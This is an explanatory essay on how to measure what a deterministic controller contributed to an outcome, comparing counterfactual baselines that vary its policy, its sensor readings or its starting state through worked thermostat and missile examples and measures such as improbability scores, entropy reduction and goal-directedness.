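# What to vary when asking what a deterministic controller changed: its policy, its inputs or the starting state

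## Why a controller that follows one path needs a counterfactual

A controller, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or a guided missile, reads part of the world through a sensor and acts on the world in response. Its policy is the rule that gives its action for each sensor reading or history of readings. Many controllers are deterministic, at least to a good approximation, meaning that the complete state of the controller and its surroundings at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state.

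To say how much a controller contributed to an outcome, such as a missile striking an aircraft or a room ending the night at 20 degrees, we have to compare that outcome with what would have happened if something had been different. A claim about what would have happened under a stated change is a counterfactual, and the outcome (or probability distribution over outcomes) used for comparison is the baseline. A single run of a deterministic controller produces only the actual outcome, so we have to construct the baseline by supposing a different policy, different sensor readings or a different starting state of the world. These suppositions can lead to different answers.

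### Optimization power in bits

Much of the discussion goes back to a measure that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, proposed in two blog posts in the autumn of 2008. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, gave the recipe briefly, and the following month *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) set it out at length. It needs a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best, and a measure of the space of outcomes, which for a finite space can be a simple count. Take the outcome y that occurred, add up the baseline probability P of every outcome at least as good, and take minus the base-2 logarithm:

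improbability score of y = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as y)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the process reaches the best one. Only one outcome in 1,024 is that good, so the score is −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. The second-best outcome scores 9 bits, because two outcomes are at least that good, and the worst scores 0. Each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, so at 20 bits that fraction is about one in a million.

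A blind draw from those 1,024 outcomes scores about 1.4 bits on average, so a small positive score is not evidence of steering. The score also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Optimisation Measures* (Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives a case with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected value of 3, while a coin toss between the best and the worst has an expected value of 2. Yet the coin toss gets the higher average score, about 0.79 bits against 0.58. The score can be repaired, but the paper proves that any measure meeting six natural-looking conditions amounts to a rescaled expected utility, which we could already use without the score.

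No such repair changes the baseline, because every formula under consideration takes it as an input. Yudkowsky describes P as giving the "unoptimized probabilities", and the score as the surprise an observer would feel on the hypothesis that no optimization process was present. The summary in the *SEQ RERUN* reposting of the essay (2012) uses an explicit counterfactual, namely how improbable success would have been without the process.

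That question can't be answered until someone describes the world without the process. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) assumes a "default distribution", which can represent either of two baselines, beliefs about what happens if nobody acts or beliefs about what happens if somebody takes a default action. One reader replied that finding the default distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a baseline that reflects this difference already contains most of what the measure was supposed to reveal. Recent formal work has mostly continued to assume the baseline. For example, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) assumes an initial probability distribution over states and defines zero optimizing power as leaving that distribution unchanged.

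An ordering of states can show that a system moved from a worse state to a better one, but it cannot replace a counterfactual on its own. *Order-theoretic optimization* points out that comparing how strongly two trajectories optimize typically requires more structure, such as a probability measure.

### Selection and control

For some processes, the baseline is easy to find. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides what people call optimization into two clusters, selection and control. In selection, a process tries many explicit options and keeps a good one. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that repeatedly constructs a candidate solution and gets feedback on its quality. The algorithm can produce any element of its search space, evaluating one candidate does not change the quality of the next, and only the final output matters.

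Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It has sensors and actuators, and it must use what it senses to decide how to steer. If it hits a hillside, it cannot try again. In his words, it "gets to traverse exactly one path", and every decision along the way affects both the result and the options that remain.

The two cases therefore call for different treatment. The problem specification for simulated annealing includes the search space, which serves as the comparison set, so someone scoring the algorithm can draw an element at random and compare it with the algorithm's output. They still have to decide how to weight the elements, but weighting them equally is an obvious candidate. The missile's specification contains no list of alternative flights. The "small target" it hits is small only relative to flights that never took place, so the analyst has to specify those flights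 and how likely each would have been.

The preference ordering need not be written anywhere inside the missile, so the analyst may have to infer that as well. An easy mistake, which *Defining optimization* lists among its difficult cases, is to declare that the system was optimizing for the exact endpoint of its trajectory, since one can say this of any trajectory.

Selection and control are harder to separate than the examples suggest. A chess program selects among many candidate moves in order to control the one game it is actually playing. Demski ends up half inclined to treat selection and control as two kinds of analysis, either of which can apply to the same object. On that view, a search algorithm also lacks a baseline when we ask how its single output changed the world outside the computer.

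An observer's own beliefs cannot directly supply the baseline, as Demski (2023) shows in *Meaning and Agency*. He uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns, so a natural baseline has the friend turning at random at each intersection. The visitor doesn't think random turns would get them to the airport, but he believes the driver knows the way, so he expects to arrive whichever turns the driver takes. Sampling from his actual beliefs would therefore give a baseline in which the car nearly always arrives, and the driver would score almost nothing. To get the intended baseline, the visitor must forget the driver's competence while keeping everything else he knows about the city. Demski doubts that there is a general recipe for this selective forgetting, since it seems to require already having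 a way to separate the agent from its surroundings.

### The controller as four equations

A small model makes it easier to see what there is to change. Let x be the starting state, and let the controller make one pass from sensing to acting:

- starting state: x
- sensor reading: s = S(x)
- action: a = π(s)
- outcome: y = F(x, a)

S is the sensor, π (pi) is the policy, and F is the physics that turns a state and an action into an outcome. For the missile, x includes the positions and speeds of missile and target, s is the heat signal at the seeker, a is the setting of the fins, and y is where the missile ends up. A real controller repeats the loop many times, but this adds nothing new in principle, because the outcome of one pass is the starting state of the next.

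Substituting each line into the one below gives y = F(x, π(S(x))). Once x and the three functions are fixed, the reading, the action and the outcome can each take only one value. A record of the actual run contains only those values.

Writing π separately from x assumes a boundary between the controller and its surroundings. That boundary is a choice, because a missile's guidance circuit is a physical object and so belongs to the complete state of the world just as the target does. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) draws the same boundary when it splits a deterministic update rule into an agent part and an environment part. It then proposes comparing other agents with a reference agent, possibly one that does nothing.

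With the boundary drawn, there are three places to make a change.

| Change | Held fixed | Resulting outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: π becomes π′ | Starting state x and reading s | F(x, π′(s)) |
| Reading: s becomes s′ | Starting state x and policy π | F(x, π(s′)) |
| Starting state: x becomes x′ | Policy π | F(x′, π(S(x′))) |

An engineer could change the missile's policy by locking its fins straight. She could change the reading by feeding the seeker a signal recorded on another flight, or change the starting state by moving the target half a mile to the left. Moving the target differs from the other two changes because x appears twice in the formula. It affects the outcome through the sensor and the policy, and also directly through F. If the missile now misses, the controller may have steered badly, or the target may have been out of reach whatever controller the missile had.

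A single alternative also can't give a useful number of bits. Suppose the engineer locks the fins, keeps x as it was, and computes the resulting outcome y′. If y′ is at least as good as what really happened, the baseline probability of doing at least that well is 1 and the score is 0. If y′ is worse, that probability is 0 and the score is infinite. To get a score in between, she needs several alternatives, each with a probability.

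### What determinism does to information

Two quantities from information theory measure such spreads. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. It equals the sum of −p log₂ p over the variable's possible values, where p is the probability of each value. A fair coin toss whose result nobody has seen has an entropy of 1 bit. A toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a toss of a coin with heads on both sides has zero.

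Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. In an example from Demski, Alice and Bob both start out thinking a coin flip is 50–50, and then Bob gets to see the coin. If Bob always reads it correctly, learning what he believes removes all of Alice's uncertainty, so his belief and the coin share 1 bit. If he misreads it one time in ten, they share about 0.53 bits. If he guesses without looking, they share 0 bits.

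If the starting state x in the four equations is known exactly, its entropy is 0. The reading, the action and the outcome all follow from x, so their entropies are 0 too. The mutual information between the sensor reading and the action is therefore 0 bits, even if the controller responds to its sensor flawlessly. Now suppose x is one of two equally likely states, the sensor tells them apart, and the policy responds to each with a different action. The mutual information is then 1 bit. The controller is the same in both calculations, so the extra bit comes entirely from considering two starting states instead of one.

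The improbability score behaves the same way if one uses the wrong P. An observer who knows x and all three functions, and who leaves the controller in place, gives the actual outcome a probability of 1. Every controller then scores 0 bits, however well it works. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that someone who knew everything would never find an optimizer. Another reader, commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power*, had already taken a similar argument to an absurd conclusion. That reader reasoned that a program can now play provably correct checkers as deterministically as water runs downhill, so perhaps playing checkers takes no optimization at all.

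The standard reply is that P describes what the observer would expect if no optimizer were present, rather than what she believes given all her evidence, so learning more about the optimizer need not change P. This is the correct reading of Yudkowsky, and it keeps the score from falling to zero. But in a deterministic world, a complete description of the starting state and the laws entails that the controller is present and acts as it does. To describe the world without the controller, one has to give up part of that description, and the mathematics of the score does not specify which part.

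Some other measures make their alternatives explicit. Empowerment, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains it, is the amount of information that a system's available actions can carry into its later sensor readings. It is 0 bits if actions do nothing, and log₂ N bits if the system can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states. Because the alternatives are all the actions the body could perform, empowerment measures what the body and its environment make possible. Two missiles with the same fins and seeker have the same empowerment even if one has a hopeless policy. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) comes closer to measuring what a given policy does. It defines its measure within causal models, which specify the effects of interventions, because it takes pursuing a goal to mean having a particular causal effect on the environment.

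### Contrast and robustness

Varying something in the chain can test whether the result would have been worse or whether it would have been the same. The first is a contrast, which Yudkowsky's score attempts to quantify. The second is a test of robustness. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) bases its definition of an optimizing system on robustness, and contrasts this with Yudkowsky's reliance on improbability.

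Alex Altair's draft *The optimization toolbox* (2023) separates counterfactual optimization from robustness. Counterfactual optimization is how far a trajectory climbed the preference ordering, minus the average climb over a set of starting states. Robustness is how much of the starting state one could alter before the climb stopped being impressive. Altair sketches an experiment on robustness in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of on-off cells that evolves by fixed rules. He would start with a glider gun, a pattern that keeps emitting small moving shapes called gliders, then flip one cell, run the grid for 1,000 generations and count the gliders. He would repeat this for each of the other cells. He had not run the experiment, but he expected a sharp divide between flips that did no damage and flips that wrecked the gun.

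Counterfactual optimization is easy to confuse with robustness. Altair suggested that counterfactual optimization would help settle whether a bottle cap counts as an optimizer. A reader objected that this seemed to be a question of robustness, because the cap would no longer keep the water in the bottle if the environment around it changed.

A process can pass either test and fail the other. A barge with an automatic rudder in a narrow canal is robust because it reaches the lock from any starting angle, but the canal walls would have guided it there with the rudder removed. A missile with its fins jammed at a lucky angle is the reverse case. It hits its target where almost every other fin setting would have missed, but it would have missed if the target had started anywhere else.

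The same set of runs can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a missile hits its target from all 1,024 equally likely starting states. That is a perfect result on a robustness test. But if an analyst uses those runs, with the controller left in place, as the baseline for an improbability score, the baseline probability of a hit is 1 and the missile scores 0 bits. A missile that could hit only from the state it actually started in would score 10 bits.

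## One thermostat, three counterfactuals, three scores

A room has a target temperature of 20 degrees. It starts one degree too cold on half of mornings, exactly on target on a quarter, and one degree too warm on the other quarter. The heater can also cool, and its four settings change the temperature by −1, 0, +1 or +2 degrees. Only ending exactly on target counts as success, so the preference ordering has two ranks, and a miss by one degree is as bad as a miss by three.

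Let x be the starting temperature minus 20. The final temperature minus 20 is then y = x + a, where a is the heater's setting, and the thermostat succeeds when y = 0. The sensor is perfect, so its reading is s = x, and the thermostat's policy is a = −s. It adds a degree when the room is cold, subtracts one when the room is warm, and otherwise does nothing. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, analyse the same rule under its engineering name, proportional control, so called because the correction is proportional to the measured error.

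The room starts cold, at −1. The thermostat reads −1 and applies +1, which brings the room to its target of 0. The thermostat's improbability score is −log₂ of the baseline probability of success, which depends on whether we vary the policy, the inputs or the starting state.

### Scoring the thermostat

The first counterfactual varies the policy, a table that lists one of four settings for each of the three possible readings. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 policies, and we install one this morning, chosen at random with equal chances. The room is still cold and the sensor still reads "cold", so only the entry for "cold" matters. Success requires that entry to be +1, which is true of 16 of the 64 policies.

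P(success) = 16/64 = 1/4, so the score is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits

The next counterfactual restores the thermostat's own policy, leaves the room cold, and gives the thermostat a reading drawn independently from the usual distribution. With probability 1/2 it receives "cold", adds a degree and succeeds. With probability 1/4 it receives "right" and leaves the room at −1. With probability 1/4 it receives "warm" and cools the room to −2.

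P(success) = 1/2, so the score is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use this operation to define the strength of a causal link. They picture the link as a wire, cut it, and feed the open end an independent signal drawn from the original signal's usual distribution. They choose that distribution because it is the only one observable from the wire alone. Using the readings typical of cold mornings would require knowing something about the room. It would also change nothing here, since a perfect sensor in a cold room always reads "cold".

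The last change is to redraw the starting temperature while keeping the policy and the sensor the same. A cold room ends at −1 + 1 = 0, a room at the right temperature ends at 0 + 0 = 0, and a warm room ends at 1 − 1 = 0.

P(success) = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so the score is −log₂(1) = 0 bits

The thermostat has done one thing, on one morning, and it scores 2 bits, 1 bit or 0 bits.

Redrawing the starting temperature also allows a different measurement. Touchette and Lloyd describe control as confining a system to a small set of states from a wide range of starting states, and they measure this by entropy reduction, the entropy of the starting state minus the entropy of the final state. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* applies the idea to building a house, where materials that could have been scattered in many ways end up in the one arrangement on the architect's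 plans. For the thermostat:

- entropy of the starting state: ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits
- entropy of the final state: 0 bits, because the room always ends on target
- entropy reduction: 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 bits

The improbability score is 0 bits because it compares this morning's result with the results on other mornings, all of which were equally good. Entropy reduction gives 1.5 bits for the same runs because it compares the spread of final temperatures with the spread of starting ones.

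### A stuck heater and a self-correcting room

Suppose next that the heater has jammed at +1, so it adds a degree every morning whatever the sensor reads. This morning that happens to be correct. If we replace its policy at random, the chance of success is 1/4, as before, and the score is 2 bits. If we scramble the reading, the heater still succeeds, so the score is 0. If we redraw the starting temperature, a cold room ends at 0, one at the right temperature ends at +1 and a warm one ends at +2. The probability of success is then 1/2, so the score is 1 bit.

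Adding 1 to the starting temperatures −1, 0 and 1 gives 0, 1 and 2 with the same probabilities, so the final entropy is still 1.5 bits and the reduction is 0. Any fixed shift leaves the entropy unchanged because it takes different starting states to different final states. Touchette and Lloyd call such transitions one-to-one.

In the remaining case, the thermostat works perfectly but makes no difference, because the room returns to 20 degrees whatever the heater does, as a small room deep inside a large heated building roughly might. Every policy, every reading and every starting temperature leads to success, so each baseline probability is 1 and each score is 0. The entropy still falls from 1.5 bits to 0, because the room's own dynamics are many-to-one. *Proof Explained*, a guide to Touchette and Lloyd's main theorem, has a similar example in which every string of five binary digits turns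 into the same output regardless of the action taken. An observer who saw only the strings might credit an effective policy for a reduction that the environment caused.

| Case | Replace the policy | Scramble the reading | Redraw the starting state | Entropy reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | P = 1/4, 2 bits | P = 1/2, 1 bit | P = 1, 0 bits | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 bits |
| Heater stuck at +1 | P = 1/4, 2 bits | P = 1, 0 bits | P = 1/2, 1 bit | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 bits |
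| Self-correcting room | P = 1, 0 bits | P = 1, 0 bits | P = 1, 0 bits | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 bits |

Each column contains a tie, and one of them ranks the broken heater first.

### Why the stuck heater can win

When starting temperatures vary, the stuck heater scores 1 bit because it fails from half of them. The thermostat's robustness lowers its score to 0, as it did for the missile that hit its target from all 1,024 starting states.

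One could avoid this by comparing the final temperature with the starting temperatures themselves. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allow a baseline of this sort, since their default distribution can describe the state of affairs before optimization. The room starts on target on a quarter of mornings, so ending there is worth −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The thermostat is no longer penalized for reliability. But the stuck heater also gets 2 bits this morning, and so does the self-correcting room, since the baseline no longer involves any device at all. (The match with the 2 bits for replacing the policy is a coincidence. There, the quarter was a share of the heater's settings, and here it is a share of mornings.)

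### What entropy reduction leaves out

Entropy reduction again ranks the thermostat above the stuck heater, by 1.5 bits to 0. It measures a kind of robustness, which is how far differences in the starting state have disappeared by the end. The thermostat removes those differences, while the stuck heater preserves them. The self-correcting room also scores 1.5 bits, because the measure doesn't compare the outcome with what would have happened if the device had behaved differently.

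Some writers would accept this tie. *The ground of optimization* treats the engine and the thing it acts on as one system, and counts it as optimizing if it tends toward a predictable target. A room with a working thermostat and a room that corrects itself both qualify, because in both, all three starting temperatures lie in the target's basin of attraction, the set of states from which the system ends up at the target. *Defining optimization* also accepts simple systems with attractors as optimizers, though it treats agents as more interesting. This approach is reasonable for deciding whether the whole room optimizes, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to pay for the thermostat.

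Entropy reduction also doesn't measure whether the room reaches the target. Suppose a technician miscalibrates the thermostat so that it picks +2 when the room is cold, +1 when it is right and 0 when it is warm. The room now ends at 21 degrees every morning. Its entropy still falls by the full 1.5 bits, though the room never ends at the target temperature. Touchette and Lloyd (2000) note in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that the ability to limit a system's entropy is necessary but not sufficient for controlling it.

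The gap can also be very large in the other direction. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its builder thinks the room would have only a 1/2,048 probability of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits when it succeeds. But the builder's uncertainty about the room without the robot was only about 0.006 bits, so the robot had almost no entropy to remove. The comment concludes that the 11 bits measure a difference between the actual world and a counterfactual one, not a reduction in anyone's uncertainty. Both quantities are in bits, but adding or subtracting them would make no sense without further argument.

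### Same action, different policy

Replacing the policy gives the thermostat and the stuck heater 2 bits each. They did the same thing to the same room this morning, and the baseline discards whichever policy was installed, so the original device affects the score only through its outcome. Drawing the replacement policies differently could raise or lower the score, but by the same amount for both devices, as long as the draw doesn't depend on which of them was there. The test detects a real contrast, since most other settings would have failed, but it doesn't show whether the device would have adjusted on a different morning.

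We can repeat the test on the other mornings. The thermostat succeeds every time, and only one of the four settings would have worked each morning, so it always scores 2 bits. The stuck heater scores 2 bits on cold mornings. On the other mornings it misses, and it scores 0 because all four settings would have done at least as well.

- thermostat: ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 2 bits on average
- stuck heater: ½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 0 = 1 bit on average
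- self-correcting room: 0 bits on average

This average separates all three cases, in what seems the right order. It measures contrast on each morning and robustness across mornings, without letting one morning's successes dilute the baseline for another. But we now need two probability distributions, one over policies and one over starting states. The average also answers a broader question than the original one, so someone who wants to know what the stuck heater contributed this morning can still argue that the answer is 2 bits.

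### What the reading contributed

Scrambling the reading is the only change in the table that gives the working thermostat a higher score than both alternatives. It tests whether the outcome depended on the thermostat having the correct information. The stuck heater scores 0 because it used no information, even though it did warm the room this morning. The thermostat in the self-correcting room also scores 0, because its use of the information had no effect.

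The thermostat's score of 1 bit is low because cold mornings are common, so a scrambled reading is often correct by luck. On a warm morning the correct reading would be "warm", which has a probability of only 1/4, so the score would be 2 bits. The score would also be 2 bits on a morning when the room starts at the right temperature. The average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits, which equals the mutual information between the reading and the setting, and also the strength that Janzing and colleagues would assign to the wire from the sensor to the thermostat. That wire has the same strength in the self-correcting room, because cutting it would scramble the heater's settings just as much, and its strength doesn't depend on whether those settings affect the temperature.

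If we pool the mornings before comparing them, we get a slightly different number. *Do-Divergence* compares a controller's results with those of taking the same mix of actions blindly. It was written about Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a tiny door, but the method applies to the room too. The thermostat uses +1 on half of mornings and 0 and −1 on a quarter each. If it used those settings at the same rates without regard to the temperature, it would succeed with probability

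½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ¼ × ¼ = 3/8.

The real thermostat always succeeds, so the divergence between the two sets of results is −log₂(3/8), or about 1.4 bits. The essay proves that this divergence cannot exceed the mutual information between observations and actions, which is 1.5 bits here. Pooling gives a result about a tenth of a bit lower because it averages the chances of success before taking the logarithm, instead of taking the logarithm for each morning and then averaging.

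Touchette and Lloyd prove a related limit on entropy reduction. They compare closed-loop control, which uses information about the state of the system, with open-loop control, which does not. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* calls the two kinds of policy "sighted" and "blind". The theorem is:

entropy reduction ≤ the most a blind policy could achieve from any distribution of starting states + mutual information between starting state and action

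In the ordinary room, a blind policy cannot reduce the entropy. Any fixed setting preserves it, and choosing settings at random raises it, from 1.5 bits to about 2.5 if all four settings are equally likely. So an observer who sees the entropy fall by 1.5 bits can infer that the heater's settings carry at least 1.5 bits of information about the starting temperature, and the thermostat's settings carry exactly that much.

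She would learn nothing from the same observation in the self-correcting room. If the three starting temperatures were equally likely, a blind policy there could remove log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of entropy, so the theorem allows a 1.5-bit reduction with no information. This is why *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* rejects the simple conjecture that entropy reduction implies mutual information.

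Touchette and Lloyd also define a controller's efficiency as the final entropy under open-loop control minus the final entropy under closed-loop control, divided by the information gathered. The working thermostat's efficiency is (1.5 − 0)/1.5 = 1, the maximum. In the self-correcting room, the same thermostat gathers the same 1.5 bits but has an efficiency of (0 − 0)/1.5 = 0. Efficiency distinguishes these two cases, which entropy reduction alone could not, because it compares the thermostat with a counterfactual policy, the best open-loop one. The stuck heater's efficiency is undefined because it gathers no information, so the formula would divide zero by zero.

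Using the best blind policy as the baseline gives no credit to blind devices that do useful work. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* contrasts noise-cancelling headphones, which sense incoming sound and produce an inverted wave, with earplugs, which block sound without sensing it. The equivalent of earplugs in the room would be a fifth heater setting that brought any starting temperature to exactly 20 degrees. A heater stuck on that setting would succeed every morning and remove all 1.5 bits of entropy without a sensor. It would still get no credit against this baseline, even though the room would miss the target on three mornings out of four with the heater off.

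## Replacing the controller's policy or its actions

An analyst who replaces a controller's policy has to decide what to put in its place. For a heater, the replacement could be the best blind policy or a switched-off heater. She can remove the controller, leave it connected but fix its output at some default action, choose each of its actions at random during the run, or draw a whole policy at random and let it run.

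On a single cold morning in the main example, random actions and random policies both succeed a quarter of the time. Their success rates differ only over several steps.

### Three degrees too cold

Suppose a room is at 17 degrees and its thermostat has three steps to bring it to 20. At each step, the thermostat sets the heater to "on", which adds one degree, or "off", which leaves the temperature unchanged. The sensor reads "cold" whenever the room is below 20 degrees, so it gives the same reading at every step. The thermostat chooses "on" each time, and the room reaches 20 degrees.

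A random policy has one entry for "cold". Half the time that entry is "on", and the heater then stays on for all three steps. If a separate coin toss determines each action instead, the heater stays on for all three steps one time in eight.

| Replacement | Probability of success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No thermostat, so the heater stays off | 0 | infinite |
| Default action "off" | 0 | infinite |
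| Default action "on" | 1 | 0 bits |
| Each action random | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Whole policy random | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The two random baselines differ because a policy that depends only on the current reading must repeat its action while the reading stays the same, but random actions can change at every step. With a more precise sensor that distinguishes one, two and three degrees too cold, a random policy has three separate entries to get right and, like random actions, succeeds only one time in eight. A better sensor could therefore triple the thermostat's score even if the heater behaved exactly as before. Letting policies depend on the history of readings has the same effect, because one "cold" reading and three in a row are different histories.

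Using random actions as the baseline avoids this problem, but the score then depends on how often the controller acts. If the thermostat decides twice as often and each "on" adds half a degree, the same warming takes six correct actions and the score is 6 bits. For a controller that acts hundreds of times a second, the score may depend more on how often it acts than on how well it steers. This baseline is attractive because it needs only a list of possible outputs. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes started from roughly the same point in 1969 when they defined what a machine "can" do.

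### Taking the controller away

In the main example, a cold room with no thermostat stays at −1, so the probability of success is 0 and the thermostat's score is infinite. If the room starts on target, it would have stayed there without the thermostat, and the score is 0. When the starting state is known, removing the thermostat can only show whether the room needed it that morning. An analyst who doesn't know the starting temperature gets a finite score of 2 bits, the same as when the starting temperatures are the baseline, but that score depends on the weather as much as on the thermostat.

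Fixing a default action gives the same results if the default is to do nothing. But if the heater's valve fails open at +1, the default succeeds on a cold morning and the thermostat scores 0. Removal and inaction can also be physically different. A missile with its fins locked straight still lands somewhere, but removing the whole missile leaves no endpoint to rank. Removing a controller changes the starting state as well as the policy, because the controller's body is part of that state.

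The tidying robot's 11 bits also came from uncertainty. If its builder became surer that the room would stay messy without the robot, and lowered the estimated chance of a tidy room from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in a million, its score would rise to about 20 bits.

The robot example was a reply to the objection that someone who knew everything would never find an optimizer. Another reader answered that for anyone with full information, there is no relevant world in which the robot doesn't clean the room. The commenter who had proposed the robot gave the standard reply that the baseline stays fixed, and added that people who distrust imagined worlds could run a controlled experiment instead. They could record what happens in a messy room with the robot, then set the room up the same way and record what happens without it.

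The experiment is a good answer to the complaint that counterfactuals exist only in someone's head, but it doesn't produce a score of 11 bits. In a deterministic world, identical rooms give the same result every time, so the score can only be 0 or infinite. To observe a frequency like 1/2,048, the experimenter would need rooms that differ from one another, and the frequency would then depend on which rooms she chose. Complete knowledge is therefore a problem for this baseline, but it makes the score infinite rather than zero for any robot that the room needs.

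### Other formulas for the same baseline

Several formulas besides the improbability score can use MacDermott's default distribution. One is meant to account for how much better some outcomes are than others. It uses the share of the default expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is minus the logarithm of that share.

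This measure gives the wrong score for the thermostat. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and the default probability of success is 1/4, then all of the expected utility above the worst outcome comes from success, so the share is 1 and a successful thermostat scores 0 bits. Adding a house fire worth −99 to the list of outcomes, with no chance of happening, changes the share to 25/99.25 and raises the score to 1.99 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel count this sensitivity to the worst outcome against the measure, but they expected a terrible outcome to push the score toward zero, whereas here it pushes the score up toward the ordinary 2 bits.

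Another formula, based on John Wentworth's translation of utility maximization into data compression, gives bits that are units of utility. Doubling the utility scale therefore doubles the difference in bits between two actions, even though the actions have not changed.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also present Scott Garrabrant's suggestion to measure the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would achieve an expected utility at least as high as the actual one, so that a controller gets no credit for effects that didn't help. They measure disturbance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the default distribution of the logarithm of each outcome's default probability divided by its new one. Against a default success rate of 1/4, a thermostat that succeeds 99 times in 100 scores about 4.2 bits. The formula works well for unreliable controllers, but it gives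 an infinite score to a deterministic controller that always hits its target, because that controller rules out failures to which the default gives some probability.

### The bottle cap

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, used a bottle cap as a counterexample to definitions of optimization that rest on improbability. A full bottle in a moving backpack will almost certainly spill without its cap, so the cap gets a high score when compared with its removal. Yet the cap senses nothing and would do the same thing in any bottle and any backpack.

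The random baselines can reverse this verdict. A cap has only one action, so randomizing its actions changes nothing and its score is 0. But this baseline holds the cap's shape fixed. If the alternatives include every other way of molding the same plastic, very few would seal the bottle, so the score is high again.

Removing the cap answers the sensible question of how much difference it made to the water, but removal is a poor test of control. It is also an incomplete measure of difference, because removing a Go player changes nothing if a hidden substitute would have won the same game.

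### How likely is each policy?

Giving all 64 of the thermostat's possible policies equal probability makes its score depend on how the manufacturer lists the settings, so this choice is less neutral than it looks. If the manufacturer adds a second button that also gives +1, a random policy's chance of success on a cold morning rises from 1/4 to 2/5, and the thermostat's score falls from 2 bits to 1.3. If the manufacturer instead adds 100 settings that overheat the room, the score rises to 6.7 bits. One commenter on the default distribution described the extreme case, in which the list of outcomes includes a vast number of ways to break the laws of physics. If all the outcomes on that list are equally likely, anything that obeys physics counts as a superb optimizer.

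Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, weights policies by simplicity. The shorter the program that produces a policy, the more probable the policy, with each extra bit of program roughly halving the probability. In a simplified form, her measure is

g = −log₂ P(a random policy has at least as high an expected utility as the actual one)

Kosoy noted that once the goal and the beliefs about the environment are fixed, this measure is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power with policies instead of outcomes. Comparing policies is useful here because a policy's expected utility depends on what it would do on every kind of morning.

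If all 64 policies have equal weight, the thermostat's policy scores −log₂(1/64) = 6 bits, because it is the only one that succeeds every morning. The stuck heater succeeds on half of mornings. Nineteen policies do at least that well, so it scores −log₂(19/64), or about 1.75 bits. In the self-correcting room, all 64 policies tie, so the score is 0.

If the four constant policies, which are the simplest, each have probability 1/8 and the other 60 share the remaining half, the thermostat's score rises to 6.9 bits and the stuck heater's to only about 1.9. Weighting by simplicity gives the thermostat more credit for responding to its sensor, because a policy that responds takes longer to describe than one that doesn't.

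Simplicity matters more when the analyst doesn't know the controller's goal. For any long sequence of actions, one can invent the goal of performing exactly that sequence, which hardly any random policy will achieve. Kosoy subtracts the goal's complexity from the score, so a table gets no credit for achieving the goal of remaining that exact table. Weighting policies by simplicity also helps, because a controller with a simple policy no longer looks improbable just because it runs for a long time.

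This may not justify the weighting for a thermostat. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and although changing the language shifts the result by no more than a constant, that constant could easily exceed 6 bits. It matters little for a very complex controller but may outweigh the score of a simple one. Simplicity is also a poor guide to which thermostat would have been on the wall instead. A catalog of thermostats on sale would be a better one.

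### Predicting actions from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also compares a controller with random action, but it scores the actions instead of the outcome. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps predict its behavior. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a controller's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random.

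The calculation allows for incompetent agents. For each level of expected utility that the controller could achieve, it finds the policy that reaches that level while otherwise being as random as possible. In a one-step problem, that policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows the policy settles on the best action. MEG uses whichever value of β predicts the real controller best:

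MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(action given reading) − log(1/number of actions)]

The paper's example is a mouse that smells cheese to its left or right and then moves left or right. If it always goes toward the cheese, MEG is 1 bit (0.69 in the paper, which uses natural logarithms). If it does this 80% of the time, MEG is about 0.28 bits (0.19). MEG is also 1 bit for a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because its behavior is just as far from random.

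Calculated across all three kinds of morning, the thermostat's MEG is 2 bits, because it always picks the one correct setting out of four. The stuck heater's MEG is about 0.21 bits, because it is right on half of mornings, compared with a quarter by chance. In the self-correcting room, MEG is 0 because no action affects success.

| Score across mornings | Working thermostat | Stuck heater | Self-correcting room |
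|---|---|---|---|
| Average improbability score, random policy | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Kosoy's comparison of policies, equal weights | 6 bits | 1.75 bits | 0 bits |
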